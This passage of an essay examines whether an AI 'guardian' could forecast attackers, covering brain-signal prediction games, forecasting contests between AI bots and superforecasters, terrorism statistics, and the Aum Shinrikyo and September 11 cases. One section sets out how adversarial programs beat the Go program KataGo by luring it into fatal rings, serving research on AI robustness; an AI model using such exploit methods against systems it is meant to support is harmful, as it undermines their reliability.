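All these machines used only past choices, but the machine in another experiment used the player's brain activity. More than a second before people make a spontaneous movement, electrodes on the scalp can detect a slow change in voltage, called the *readiness potential*, over the brain areas that control movement.

Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2015), in *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements*, used this signal in a game. After a green light came on, players waited about two seconds and could then press a floor button with one foot whenever they liked. They earned points if they pressed it before a red light appeared, and had to stop if the red light came first. In the first stage, the red light came on at random while the researchers recorded each player's brain activity. They used the recordings to train a classifier, a program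 that distinguished the moments before a movement from other moments. In the second stage, the red light came on when the classifier detected a movement coming. In the third, the researchers asked players to move unpredictably to avoid triggering the red light.

The players could not do this. Their readiness potentials kept the same shape, and the red light kept coming on. A conference abstract on the experiment, *A Man vs. Machine Shootout Duel* (Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues, 2015), reported that players were unable to win. But they could cancel a movement, though only if the red light came on more than about 200 milliseconds before it began. *Probing for Intentions* describes another method that puts this point of no return at about 130 milliseconds. The classifier could therefore correctly forecast a movement that the person then cancelled on seeing the light.

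The players may have needed better feedback, since the red light showed only that the signal had been large enough to trigger it. In *Suppress Me if You Can*, Schultze-Kraft, Jonany and colleagues (2021) gave people a score after every movement, which was higher when the readiness potential was stronger. They analysed data from 19 participants, who each pressed a pedal 300 times while looking for a mental trick that would lower the score.

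The scores did not fall. The data were about four and a half times more likely if the participants had learned nothing than if they had learned to lower their scores, which the researchers call moderate evidence. Yet when participants rated their influence over the scores, they most often chose the middle of the scale. One movement in five came after an unusually small signal, but nobody learned to produce such movements on purpose. The training may have been too short, since paralysed patients in earlier studies took weeks or months to learn to control a related brain signal.

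This method has serious limits as a way to predict attacks. The classifier predicted when and whether a person would press the button, but not what he would do, as *Free Will and Neuroscience* points out. The forecast came about a second in advance at best, and the player wore electrodes. The researchers in the later study also asked participants not to plan their movements, whereas an attacker plans his. According to *Consciousness, decision making, and volition*, the signal seems to be absent before deliberate choices in some recent experiments. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* warns more generally that brain signals that are easy to interpret in a controlled task may have other causes in a more complex setting. A guardian might invent better sensors, which might overcome some of these problems, but a faster computer reading the same electrodes probably would not.

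### Weak players who beat superhuman Go programs

In all these games, nobody could be much stronger than a player who tossed a coin. In Go, by contrast, skill decides the game, and the best programs have been far stronger than any human since about 2017. Anyone can download one of them, KataGo.

In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It learned where KataGo made mistakes by playing a very large number of games against a fixed copy of it, and ended up winning more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Ordinary amateurs could still beat the new program. Its best method was to lure KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group of the new program's stones, and then to surround the ring and capture it. KataGo did not react to the danger until it was too late.

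People could use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked with the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 out of 15 against a KataGo-based player without a computer's help during play. The adversary still won roughly seven games in ten when KataGo considered about ten million positions before each move, far more than it needs to beat any professional. KataGo misjudged the ring, and looking further ahead only partly made up for that.

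KataGo's developer then trained it on positions containing such rings. In 2024 some of the same researchers tested this defense and two of their own. One was to train KataGo repeatedly against new attackers, and the other was to use a different type of neural network. Some of the defended programs held off the old attack, but newly trained adversaries beat all three in about 91, 81 and 78 percent of games respectively, mostly with new versions of the ring.

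This is the best experimental evidence that a much weaker opponent can defeat a superhuman system, and the method doesn't depend on randomizing. But the adversary, from which Pelrine learned the method, needed a copy of KataGo to practise on, an unlimited number of losses, and a great deal of computing power. Few attackers could practise like this on a guardian that kept its software secret and changed after every attempt. Still, the adversary occasionally beat other strong Go programs that it had never practised against, so attackers might learn something by practising on a similar system. The developers of the defended programs also knew exactly what kind of attack to expect, while a guardian might not learn of its own blind spot until somebody had exploited it.

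### From repeated games to one attack

The penny-matching machines needed many rounds to gain a small advantage. Shannon's machine could predict a player's choice only after the player had been in the same situation twice, and a terrorist group may attack only once. Defenders could instead study the attackers' other choices, such as the routes they drive or the passwords they pick. None of these experiments tested whether habits in trivial choices carry over to serious ones.

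Even with plenty of practice, the machine's advantage was modest. Suppose an attacker chooses between two equally valuable cities in his head, as casually as the volunteers chose heads or tails, and a guardian with enough guards for one city predicts his choice correctly 60 percent of the time. The guardian would stop 60 of 100 such attacks, instead of the 50 it would stop by guessing. The improvement is useful if the cities are replaceable, but 40 attacks would still succeed.

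In other respects the experiments may underestimate how predictable attackers are. Researchers wanted to study randomness, so they chose tasks in which people had no reason to prefer one option. An attacker usually has reasons to prefer one target. A city may be closer to his home, contain the people he hates, or be the only place where he has friends to hide him. A guardian that knew these facts might predict his choice much better than any machine has predicted people's attempts to choose at random.

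A player can also use a random device instead of choosing in his head, and any phone can now serve as one. Kleinberg and colleagues had to ask people not to use a coin, and set a time limit to discourage it, because coin flips would have left nothing to predict. Kim and colleagues note that people have long used dice and cards for randomness, perhaps because they sensed that they could not produce it themselves.

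A person who uses a die to make a choice randomizes only among the options he has listed, and a guardian might be able to predict the list. He may also roll again if he dislikes the result, in which case his preferences affect the choice. But if he accepts the first roll, the habits seen in these experiments won't help predict it. The evidence that people randomize badly therefore helps a guardian only against people who don't use a die or similar device, and anyone who knows a machine is trying to predict him has a good reason to use one.

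## Forecasting tests in which nobody resists the forecaster

Few people act randomly to avoid being predicted. Most never see a forecast about themselves and wouldn't bother to defy one. Researchers have often tested how well they can predict what such people will do and what will happen to them. Someone who hides and reacts should usually be harder to predict, so a method that does badly in these tests would probably do worse against a terrorist.

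### Individual lives

The American study Fragile Families has followed several thousand children born in large cities around 2000, with interviews at birth and at ages 1, 3, 5 and 9. Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg and colleagues turned it into a competition, the Fragile Families Challenge, and published the results in 2020. They gave researchers up to 12,942 facts about each of 4,242 families and asked them to predict six outcomes when the child was 15: the child's grades, the child's perseverance, the family's material hardship, eviction, whether the main carer had lost a job, and whether the carer had joined job training. The teams could see the outcomes for half of the families, and the organizers scored their predictions on other families. The competition drew 160 teams, many of which used machine learning.

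The score compared a team's squared errors with those from predicting the average for every family. A score of 0 meant no improvement and 1 meant perfect prediction. The best entries reached about 0.23 for hardship, 0.19 for grades and roughly 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.19 means the typical error shrank by only a tenth. A simple formula using four facts chosen by an expert did nearly as well as the best machine learning. The teams also tended to go wrong on the same families, which suggests the data limited them more than their methods did.

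To find out why, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families and published their analysis in 2024. They separated *learning error*, which better methods or more families would reduce, from *irreducible error*, which would remain even with the best possible use of the data. Irreducible error has several causes. A parent may die when the child is twelve, three years after the last interview. A neighbour may help with homework every evening, but no interviewer asked about neighbours. An interviewer may also ask the right question and get a vague answer. A guardian with more computing power would reduce only the learning error. With more sensors, it could also notice the neighbour and would learn of the parent's death when it happened, but it still might not have foreseen the death when the child was nine.

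Sune Lehmann and colleagues in Denmark had far more data. They trained a model called life2vec on government records of the jobs, incomes, addresses and illnesses of about six million people from 2008 to 2015, treating the events of a life much as a language model treats the words of a text. They then tested it on people aged 35 to 65, half of whom died within the next four years. The model correctly predicted who would live or die in 78 percent of cases, clearly better than older methods.

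The 78 percent accuracy figure depends on the even split between the living and the dead. If 1.5 percent of people this age die within four years, and the model is right about 78 percent of both groups, only about one flagged person in twenty would die. Most of these deaths are caused by illness, which appears in medical records years earlier. Plotters of mass murder are far rarer than people who die at this age.

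In 2025 Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues published Centaur, a language model they trained to imitate people's choices, using more than ten million choices by some 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every case, it predicted new participants' choices better than the models psychologists had designed for particular experiments. On average it gave a probability of about 64 percent to the choice a person made, compared with 57 percent for the older models. Wei Liu and Nai Ding later showed that Centaur still did well on some tasks without the instructions that explained them, so it may rely partly on patterns in people's previous choices, as Shannon's machine did.

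The results for survey answers vary a great deal. Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave a language model transcripts of two-hour interviews with about 1,000 people and had it answer a standard social survey as each person. When the people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched only about 81 percent of their own answers, which limits what any model can achieve here. The model was 85 percent as accurate as the people were. But in 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" from people's answers to more than 500 questions and tested them in 19 new studies. The twins' answers had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with the people's own, so the twins accounted for roughly 4 percent of the differences between people.

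The social survey may have been easier to predict because it covers settled opinions, while the new studies included many unfamiliar tasks. If so, a guardian would predict a plotter's politics much better than his next decision. The guardian also would not have the interview.

### People who forecast events well

World events may be easier to forecast than individual lives, because they often depend on many people whose quirks partly cancel out. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a tournament in which five teams and a control group gave probabilities for hundreds of events, most between a month and a year away. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers recruited thousands of volunteers, and their team won.

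After each year they picked the most accurate 2 percent, called them *superforecasters*, and put them together in teams. Some people top any ranking by luck, but about 70 percent of the superforecasters kept their rank the following year. A 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

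### How AI systems caught up

In 2024 language models were much worse at forecasting than the best people. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested newer models on 464 questions from Metaculus, a website where the public makes forecasts. The models seemed to beat the crowd but did significantly worse than a group of experts. Some researchers had already reported that models equalled superforecasters, but they had tested the models on past events. Such results may be unreliable because the answer can leak into the material a model reads, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's own tests.

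Metaculus avoids this by asking about the future. Since 2024 it has run contests between AI bots and ten professional forecasters with strong records (the "Pros"). It hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots and compares the combined forecast of the best bots with that of the Pros. To score a yes-or-no question, it divides the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome by the probability the Pros gave it, then multiplies the natural logarithm of the result by 100. A negative score means the Pros did better.

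| Contest | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval | Probability from the Pros where the bots gave 50% to what happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 56% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 55% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 60% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 61% |
| January to April 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 51% |

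The last column is converted from the average score. For a year the bots did not gain on the Pros, and then the gap almost closed. In the 2026 contest, which had 99 shared questions, Metaculus could no longer show that the Pros were better, although they did better on 64 percent of the questions and nine of the ten Pros individually outscored every bot.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, runs a larger test called ForecastBench. Each round has 250 *dataset questions*, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics and records of armed conflict, and 250 *market questions* from forecasting sites. In 2025 the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the models 0.017 Brier points behind the superforecasters. The models were gaining about 0.015 a year, and the institute extrapolated that they would catch up in November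 2026.

They did so a few months early. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41 percent of the time. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, but for them that probability was only 14 to 16 percent. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters, which no AI had done before. The institute cautions that the results support parity more than an AI lead, and that the human forecasts date from 2024.

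Good Judgment, which grew out of Tetlock and Mellers's project and sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasters worked largely alone, although research shows that teams do better, and that they hardly updated their forecasts. It also complains that some market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, need no judgment about unprecedented events. These are fair points, and the institute plans to test superforecasters again this autumn. But the company also cites Metaculus's Pros as leading by a large margin, which was no longer true in 2026.

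A more serious problem is that both people and programs could see the market's price on market questions. Good Judgment notes that the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated the score someone would get by copying the market price. For market questions, ForecastBench subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due from the forecaster's squared error, then converts the result to a scale on which 50 is as good as always saying "50 percent" and 100 is perfect. The price entrants saw was ten days older. The standings on 11 August 2026 were as follows.

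| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters (forecasts from July 2024) | 75.6 |
| Anyone who copied the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Anyone who copied the older price that entrants saw | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The same models without the price | 51.5 |

Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly worse than the market price. None was demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi and the superforecasters came close. Some of the models tested are old, and a good system can presumably find a current price by itself. Still, the last two rows show how much having a price improved the models' forecasts. Nobody runs a market on whether a particular stranger is growing a virus in his garage, so a guardian would have to forecast that without a market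 price.

In the Metaculus Cup, people and bots compete directly. Each Cup lasts about four months and has around fifty questions. Entrants can change their forecasts, and those who stay closest to the truth for longest score the most points. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, reports that humans took the first two places in the spring of 2026 and an AI came third. In July, forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot a 15 percent chance of winning the summer Cup. A bot won it on 5 September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of a ship.

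A Cup is a small sample, and the humans who enter aren't necessarily the best in the world. Two people and two AIs from the spring's top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer. With hundreds of entrants, that indicates skill, but the other six had fallen out of the top ten. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, compares the results to exhibition matches. A year earlier, the author wrote that language models could not compete with the best people, and now thinks they are close.

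Some bot owners have also made money on betting markets. One of Preseen's founders turned $35 into $1.94 million on the betting site Kalshi in seven months. But bots that lose money don't make the news. Alexander also attributes part of such profits to speed, since a bot can search hundreds of markets for a wrong price while a person studies one.

In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly teams using simple software. They thought much of the error in such forecasts was irreducible. So far no test has shown an AI clearly beating a trained team, so their prediction has not failed. But it looks less safe now than when the Pros led by 20 points. Human forecasters also increasingly use AI for research,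 so it is becoming harder to find a team that works without AI to compare with.

### Whether there is much left to gain

Daniel Reeves, a computer scientist, thinks the best human forecasters are probably already near the limit of what anyone can foresee, in which case AI systems will level off soon after passing them. *Prediction Without Markets* (2010), by Goel, Reeves and colleagues, compared betting markets with polls and simple statistical models on thousands of baseball and American football games and on film earnings. The markets were the most accurate, but only slightly. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Reeves concludes that most predictions are about as hard as predicting next month's weather, because small causes that nobody can track decide the outcome.

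Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that the study's small margins, about 3 percent for sport and 6 percent for films, are misleading. Adding how often each team had won to a model that used only which team was playing at home improved it by 0.8 percentage points. Switching to a betting market added another 0.4 points, half as much. Sport is also an odd place to look for a general limit, since leagues work hard to keep games uncertain. On Metaculus's mostly geopolitical questions, the Pros' Brier scores are 0.13 better than an uninformed guess, whereas the markets' scores in sport were only 0.04 better. If the limit in geopolitics were as tight as the one in sport, the Pros could not score so well.

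Alexander estimates where the limit might be on a scale where an average person scores 0, the Pros about 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. If AI improved on the best people by as much as the markets improved on simple models in Reeves's study, it would reach about 56. If it improved by as much as Samotsvety, an exceptionally successful forecasting team, says it improved on earlier superforecasters, it would reach about 65. He gives AI about a 70 percent chance of far outperforming the best people, and admits that some of the figures are rough guesses.

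His argument against a limit at today's human level seems sound to me for geopolitics, but the estimates of 56 and 65 rest only on the assumption that the next improvement will be as large as some past one.

The limit also differs from question to question, and a Brier score alone doesn't show whether a forecaster has reached it. People learn that a forecaster missed something only when somebody else does better.

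More computing power has helped so far, since much of the progress came from larger language models. Spending beyond that seems to matter less. According to the Hindustan Times, Jeffrey Liang spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the bot that won the summer Cup, and it beat four companies that had together raised more than 15 million dollars. In Metaculus's 2026 contest, teams of two to ten bots did about equally well, and larger teams did worse as weaker bots joined. The bots may be approaching the limit of what anyone can predict from the same public news, in which case new information would help them more than further calculation. A guardian with its own sensors would have a higher limit than any of these systems.

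### Forecasts that depend on an action, and distant forecasts

A guardian choosing between countermeasures needs a forecast for each one, called a *conditional forecast*. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional forecasts in about 2025, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute told Astral Codex Ten in 2026 that they expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. They are preparing a new test, which may show that this weakness has shrunk.

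Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a decision-maker. Suppose a government raises its alert level whenever it sees signs of a plot. Attacks may then be more common after alerts than at other times, even if every alert prevents some. A forecaster would then be right that an attack is more likely if the government raises the alert, but a government that stopped issuing alerts for that reason would be less safe. It needs a *causal forecast*, a prediction of how the alert itself changes the chance of an attack.

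One approach is to forecast every combination of circumstances that might matter. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, which would exhaust a human team but be little work for an AI system. At least one company tries something like this, though nobody has published a study of how well it works. The institute's researchers are using the strategy game Freeciv to check causal forecasts, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

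Forecasts of distant events are hard to test simply because researchers have to wait for the outcomes. The Metaculus Cup covers four months, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* noted in April 2026 that the ForecastBench questions with known answers mostly had the shortest horizons. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the company Mantic, thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have checked.

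In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about long-term dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 near-term questions that had been resolved by mid-2025 and found that the two groups did equally well. Their forecasts for the rest of the century remain untested.

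### Events the tests leave out

Organizers can score a forecaster only on questions that somebody has thought of, that have a public answer, and that resolve soon. The catastrophes a guardian would have to prevent often fail at least one of these conditions.

Some events are too rare to test forecasts of them well. Suppose one forecaster gives each of many similar plots a 1 percent chance of success, and another gives each a 0.1 percent chance. If the first is right, 300 plots would include at least one success about 95 percent of the time, so 300 failures would be good evidence against her. With only 20 plots, there would probably be no successes, and the two would earn almost the same Brier score despite the tenfold difference in their estimates. IARPA's organizers mostly chose questions with sensible answers between 10 and 90 percent, which made it easier to tell good forecasters from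 bad ones but excluded nearly all disasters.

Forecasts about secret events can't be checked if the outcome stays secret. If a government abandons a hidden weapons program, or a plot collapses without police ever learning of it, the question stays open or resolves wrongly. Some test questions do involve secret plans, such as the spring Cup's question on whether the United States would attack Iran. The planners of such an attack hide their intentions from the other side, but forecasters could still use troop movements, speeches and the history of the dispute. A few people plotting in a rented house may leave no such evidence.

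Hardly anyone in the tests also gains by making a particular forecast wrong. Ministers and oil traders do not study a bot's prediction in order to defy it, so publishing the forecast barely changes the event. Even the armed groups in ForecastBench's conflict records are fighting each other and have no reason to care about the benchmark. But an attacker with access to the same bot could ask it which of his plans looked least likely and choose that one.

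These tests leave out new kinds of events because a question writer has to describe an event before anyone can forecast it. Much of an AI forecaster's advantage comes from quickly gathering base rates from the past, and there are none for a weapon that nobody has built. Both kinds of forecaster have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI itself, where the recent past has been a poor guide. A forecaster asked about a named new weapon can at least reason from physics and similar cases, but none of these tests measured whether anyone would have thought to ask about it.

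## The record of forecasting terrorism

Terrorists gain by making forecasts about them wrong, unlike the ministers and oil traders in forecasting tests. How well researchers can predict terrorism depends mostly on how specific the forecast is. They can roughly estimate the worldwide rate of very deadly attacks and often predict where an existing campaign will strike next week. They do much worse at picking out plotters from a whole population or warning of a method that nobody has used before.

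### How deadly attacks get

Most terrorist attacks kill few people. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) used an American database of attacks worldwide since 1968, in which 9,101 deadly attacks killed an average of 4.35 people each. The attack on New York on September 11, 2001 killed 2,749. If deaths per attack followed a bell curve, as people's heights roughly do, an attack that large would be 87 standard deviations above the average and would never happen.

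Above about 12 deaths, the numbers instead fit a *power law*, which has a *heavy tail*, meaning that extreme values are rare but far from impossible. Clauset and colleagues estimated an exponent of 2.38, which means that attacks become about 24 times rarer each time the number of deaths rises tenfold. For every 24 attacks that kill at least 20 people, for example, about one kills at least 200. They calculated that if Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now, some 60,000 people would be as tall as the tallest man on record (2.72 metres), and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. They concluded that the New York attack fits the same statistical pattern as smaller ones.

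Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, estimated how likely an attack as deadly as the one on New York on September 11, 2001 had been. They took 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007 and removed the New York attack. The deadliest remaining attack was a truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, which killed about 500 people. They then drew thousands of random samples from the remaining attacks, fitted a curve to the deadliest attacks in each sample, and used the curve to calculate the chance of at least one attack as deadly as New York's. They also forecast the decade from 2012 to 2021 at three different rates of deadly attacks. They used three types of curve because the data could not show which was right.

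| Type of curve | Chance in 1968–2007 | 2012–2021, 400 attacks a year | 2012–2021, 2,000 a year | 2012–2021, 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 30% | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 4% | 19% | 64% |

A version of the power law that also allowed for uncertainty about where the tail begins gave a probability of 35 percent for 1968–2007. With a probability between 11 and 35 percent, an attack of that size should not have astonished a statistician. But *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), a comment in the same journal, points out that the forecasts for 2012–2021 range from 4 to 94 percent, and that the rate of attacks can change greatly within a few years. According to *Modeling Terror Attacks with Self-Exciting Point Processes*, terrorism killed about 8,000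 people worldwide in 2010 and 44,000 in 2014.

No attack between 2012 and 2021 killed as many as 2,749 people. At 2,000 attacks a year, the probability of a decade without such an attack was 81 percent under the log-normal curve and 54 percent under the power law, so its absence favours the log-normal by only 1.5 to 1. It would take more than seven such decades in a row to favour it by 20 to 1. Clauset and Woodard ran 100,000 random samples for each forecast, and running more would not narrow the range, because the uncertainty comes from the small number of very deadly attacks.

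A forecast of this kind could help a government decide how many hospital beds or how much insurance it needs. It doesn't predict who will attack or where, as Clauset and Woodard acknowledge.

### Where the next attack will be

Python, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting non-state terrorism worldwide*, made much more specific forecasts. They divided the inhabited parts of the countries that had suffered terrorism into 26,551 squares, each about 55 kilometres across at the equator, and tried to predict a week ahead which squares would have an attack. Their models used 20 lasting features of each place, such as roads and night-time lights, and 14 measures of recent attacks. They tested the models on data from 2012 to 2016.

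The best model for each region gave a higher score to a square and week with an attack than to one without between 81 and 97 percent of the time. But about 99.8 percent of the combinations of square and week had no attack, so even a good ranking can put many quiet places above the dangerous ones. A more useful measure is *precision*, the share of alarms that a real attack follows. Averaged over stricter and looser alarm settings, the best models' precision was between 17 and 51 percent in the Middle East and North Africa, South Asia and Southeast Asia. In five regions where terrorism is very rare, including North America and East Asia, it was between 0.2 and 2 percent. The best model in Central Asia did 63 times better than random guessing, but roughly 70 of its alarms were false for each one that was right.

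Python and colleagues also compared their models with simple ones that used only past attacks. Their models did better in most regions, particularly where attacks were common, but the most informative feature overall was the time since the last attack in the same square. The models therefore did best at predicting that a group would keep attacking the places it could already reach. The Next Web's *Scientists have developed models to predict terrorist attacks* (2021) reported that the team found sporadic "black swan" attacks almost impossible to predict.

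*Common statistical patterns in urban terrorism*, a study of more than 30,000 events over 13 years, found that the gaps between attacks in a city are random, so the time since the last attack is almost no help in predicting the next. If a city suffers an attack every ten weeks on average, the best forecast for any week would then be about 10 percent, and more computing power would not improve it. This seems to conflict with Python's result, but both could be true if each city's rate of attacks changes slowly as groups arrive and leave.

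*Predicting terrorist attacks in the United States using localized news data* tried to forecast attacks by state and day. In four of the five hardest-hit states, when its best model compared a day with an attack to a day without one, it ranked the attack day higher at least two-thirds of the time, compared with half for random guessing. Iraq had 2,466 attacks in 2017 alone, so a model has far more data to learn from there.

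Some studies report much higher figures. *Understanding the dynamics of terrorism events with multiple-discipline datasets* (Ding, Ge and colleagues, 2017) claimed a 96.6 percent success rate in predicting where attacks would happen in 2015, including 2,037 places that had never had one. That figure is hard to compare with Python's results because police can't use a forecast for a whole year to decide when to respond. Accuracy alone also means little when attacks are this rare, since always predicting "no attack" in Python's data would be right 99.8 percent of the time.

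These researchers all tested their models on past attacks by groups that had never seen the forecasts. Python and colleagues warn that groups might move their attacks if the police acted on such predictions, although having to use a worse target would at least be a setback for them.

### Three million false alarms

After 2001, American officials hoped that *data mining*, a computer search of large collections of records for telltale patterns, could find terrorists before they acted. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) warned that even well-managed programs would probably produce many false alarms, which would intrude on the privacy of ordinary people. The council's committee thought that data mining had worked for consumer fraud but was less helpful against terrorism, because so little is known about which patterns indicate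 it. A bank, by contrast, sees thousands of stolen cards a month and soon learns whether each suspicion was right. According to The Noisy Channel's *nrc report data mining wont find the terrorists* (2008), the report called automated identification of terrorists "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable" as a goal for developers.

Even if plotters were ten times as common as Bostrom's one person in a million, a test that is 99 percent accurate for both plotters and everyone else would produce mostly false alarms. Among 300 million people, it would flag 2,970 of the 3,000 plotters and about 3 million innocent people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand would be a plotter.

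Better evidence could change this a great deal. Before the test, the odds that a person is a plotter are 1 to 99,999, and a positive result multiplies those odds by 99. A positive result on a second, equally accurate and independent test multiplies them by 99 again. The last row of the table shows the results when investigators start with 1,000 contacts of a known plotter, ten of whom are plotters themselves.

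| Evidence | Plotters flagged | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One test of the whole population | 2,970 | 3 million |
| Two independent tests | 2,940 | 30,000 |
| Three independent tests | 2,911 | 300 |
| One test of a known plotter's contacts | 10 | 10 |

Three independent tests would therefore nearly solve the problem, but independent tests are hard to find. A chemistry student who often visits relatives abroad and sends them money might fail tests of his purchases, travel and bank transfers, all for innocent reasons. If one person in 10,000 has a life like this, 30,000 innocent people will stay on the list however many tests of this sort the government adds. An informant or an intercepted message is more useful because it depends little on what the person buys or where he travels.

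A guardian with a lot of computing power could also follow up more alarms. Ten hours of human work on each of 3 million people would occupy about 15,000 investigators for a year, whereas a guardian might read every file in an afternoon. That would help if the files contained the evidence, though people might object to a machine reading them. The guardian would still struggle to check that its test catches 99 percent of plotters, because it would know of very few, and only those who had failed to hide.

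### Metal detectors and kidnappings

Hijackings of American aircraft fell sharply after 1972. *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1960-1976* links the fall to a greater chance of capture and prison. From 1973, airports also had to search all passengers and their hand luggage. A model that extrapolated from the years before 1973 would have predicted far too many hijackings. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, summarizes a review of five studies that also found fewer hijackings after airports tightened security, though none of the studies covered measures taken since 2001.

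Some terrorists seem to have changed their methods in response to metal detectors. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler analysed quarterly data on transnational terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. Their statistical method let the level of each kind of attack depend on recent levels of the others, so it could show whether a policy against one kind affected the rest. Metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations increased. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* reports that Enders found a one-for-one switch from hijackings to other complicated operations such as kidnappings.

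Even a one-for-one switch from hijacking to kidnapping could save lives, since a hijacker may hold a hundred people and a kidnapper usually holds one. *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion* (Hsu and Apel, 2015) cites a long tradition of crime research which finds that displacement, or switching to other crimes, is far from inevitable, and that prevention often reduces crimes it was not aimed at. Whether attackers switch depends largely on what they want. Many American hijackers around 1970 wanted to fly to Cuba, and kidnapping a diplomat would not have got them there. A group that wanted hostages to exchange for prisoners could take them without hijacking a plane.

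A forecaster who understood what each group wanted might have predicted which other attacks would increase, but not who the next victim would be. With 84 quarters of data, that understanding would help considerably, but more computing power would help little.

### Aum Shinrikyo

On 27 June 1994 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a religious group led by Shoko Asahara, released sarin, a nerve gas, in the Japanese city of Matsumoto, killing seven people and injuring more than 500. On 20 March 1995 the group released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 12 and injuring as many as 5,500.

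States had prepared for decades for nerve gas attacks by other states, but there was hardly any precedent for a private group making its own. After the Matsumoto attack, the threat was no longer hypothetical in Japan. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* records that Japanese newspapers reported sarin at or near Aum's commune in 1994 and 1995 and linked the group to Matsumoto, which Aum denied. Meanwhile, the Matsumoto police had suspected a local man who had reported the gas and whose wife was injured.

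The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) traced murders, kidnappings and burglaries by Aum almost back to the date it gained legal status. Most people outside Japan had never heard of the group. Yet it had run an office in New York since 1987 and had looked for weapons in Russia and uranium in Australia, as the Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Cult a Threat to U.S., Panel Told* reported from the subcommittee's hearing. People in Japan had repeatedly complained to the police about Aum, but the police investigated very little because it was a religion.

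Before Aum's subway attack, the police already had signs of both the weapon and the group, but they had not investigated thoroughly enough to connect them. Searching all of Japan's roughly 180,000 registered religious bodies for chemical weapons would have been absurd, but very few had both chemical residue near their buildings and a history of complaints about abductions. A guardian would probably have identified Aum from this evidence if the law had allowed it to investigate religious groups. It would also have needed to predict how Aum would react to the investigation. Japanese courts later found that Aum attacked the subway to disrupt a police raid that it expected. The raid took place two days after the attack.

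### September 11

The 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry, examined what the government could have known about the attacks of September 11, 2001, in which 19 men hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. Its chapter *Foresight-and Hindsight* shows that the general forecast was good. In July 1995 an intelligence estimate predicted more terrorist attacks inside the United States and named the White House, the Capitol, Wall Street and civil aviation among the likely targets. But the last such estimate before the attacks, in 1997, mentioned Osama bin Laden in only three sentences and did not mention his organization, al Qaeda.

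Several people had also imagined the method:

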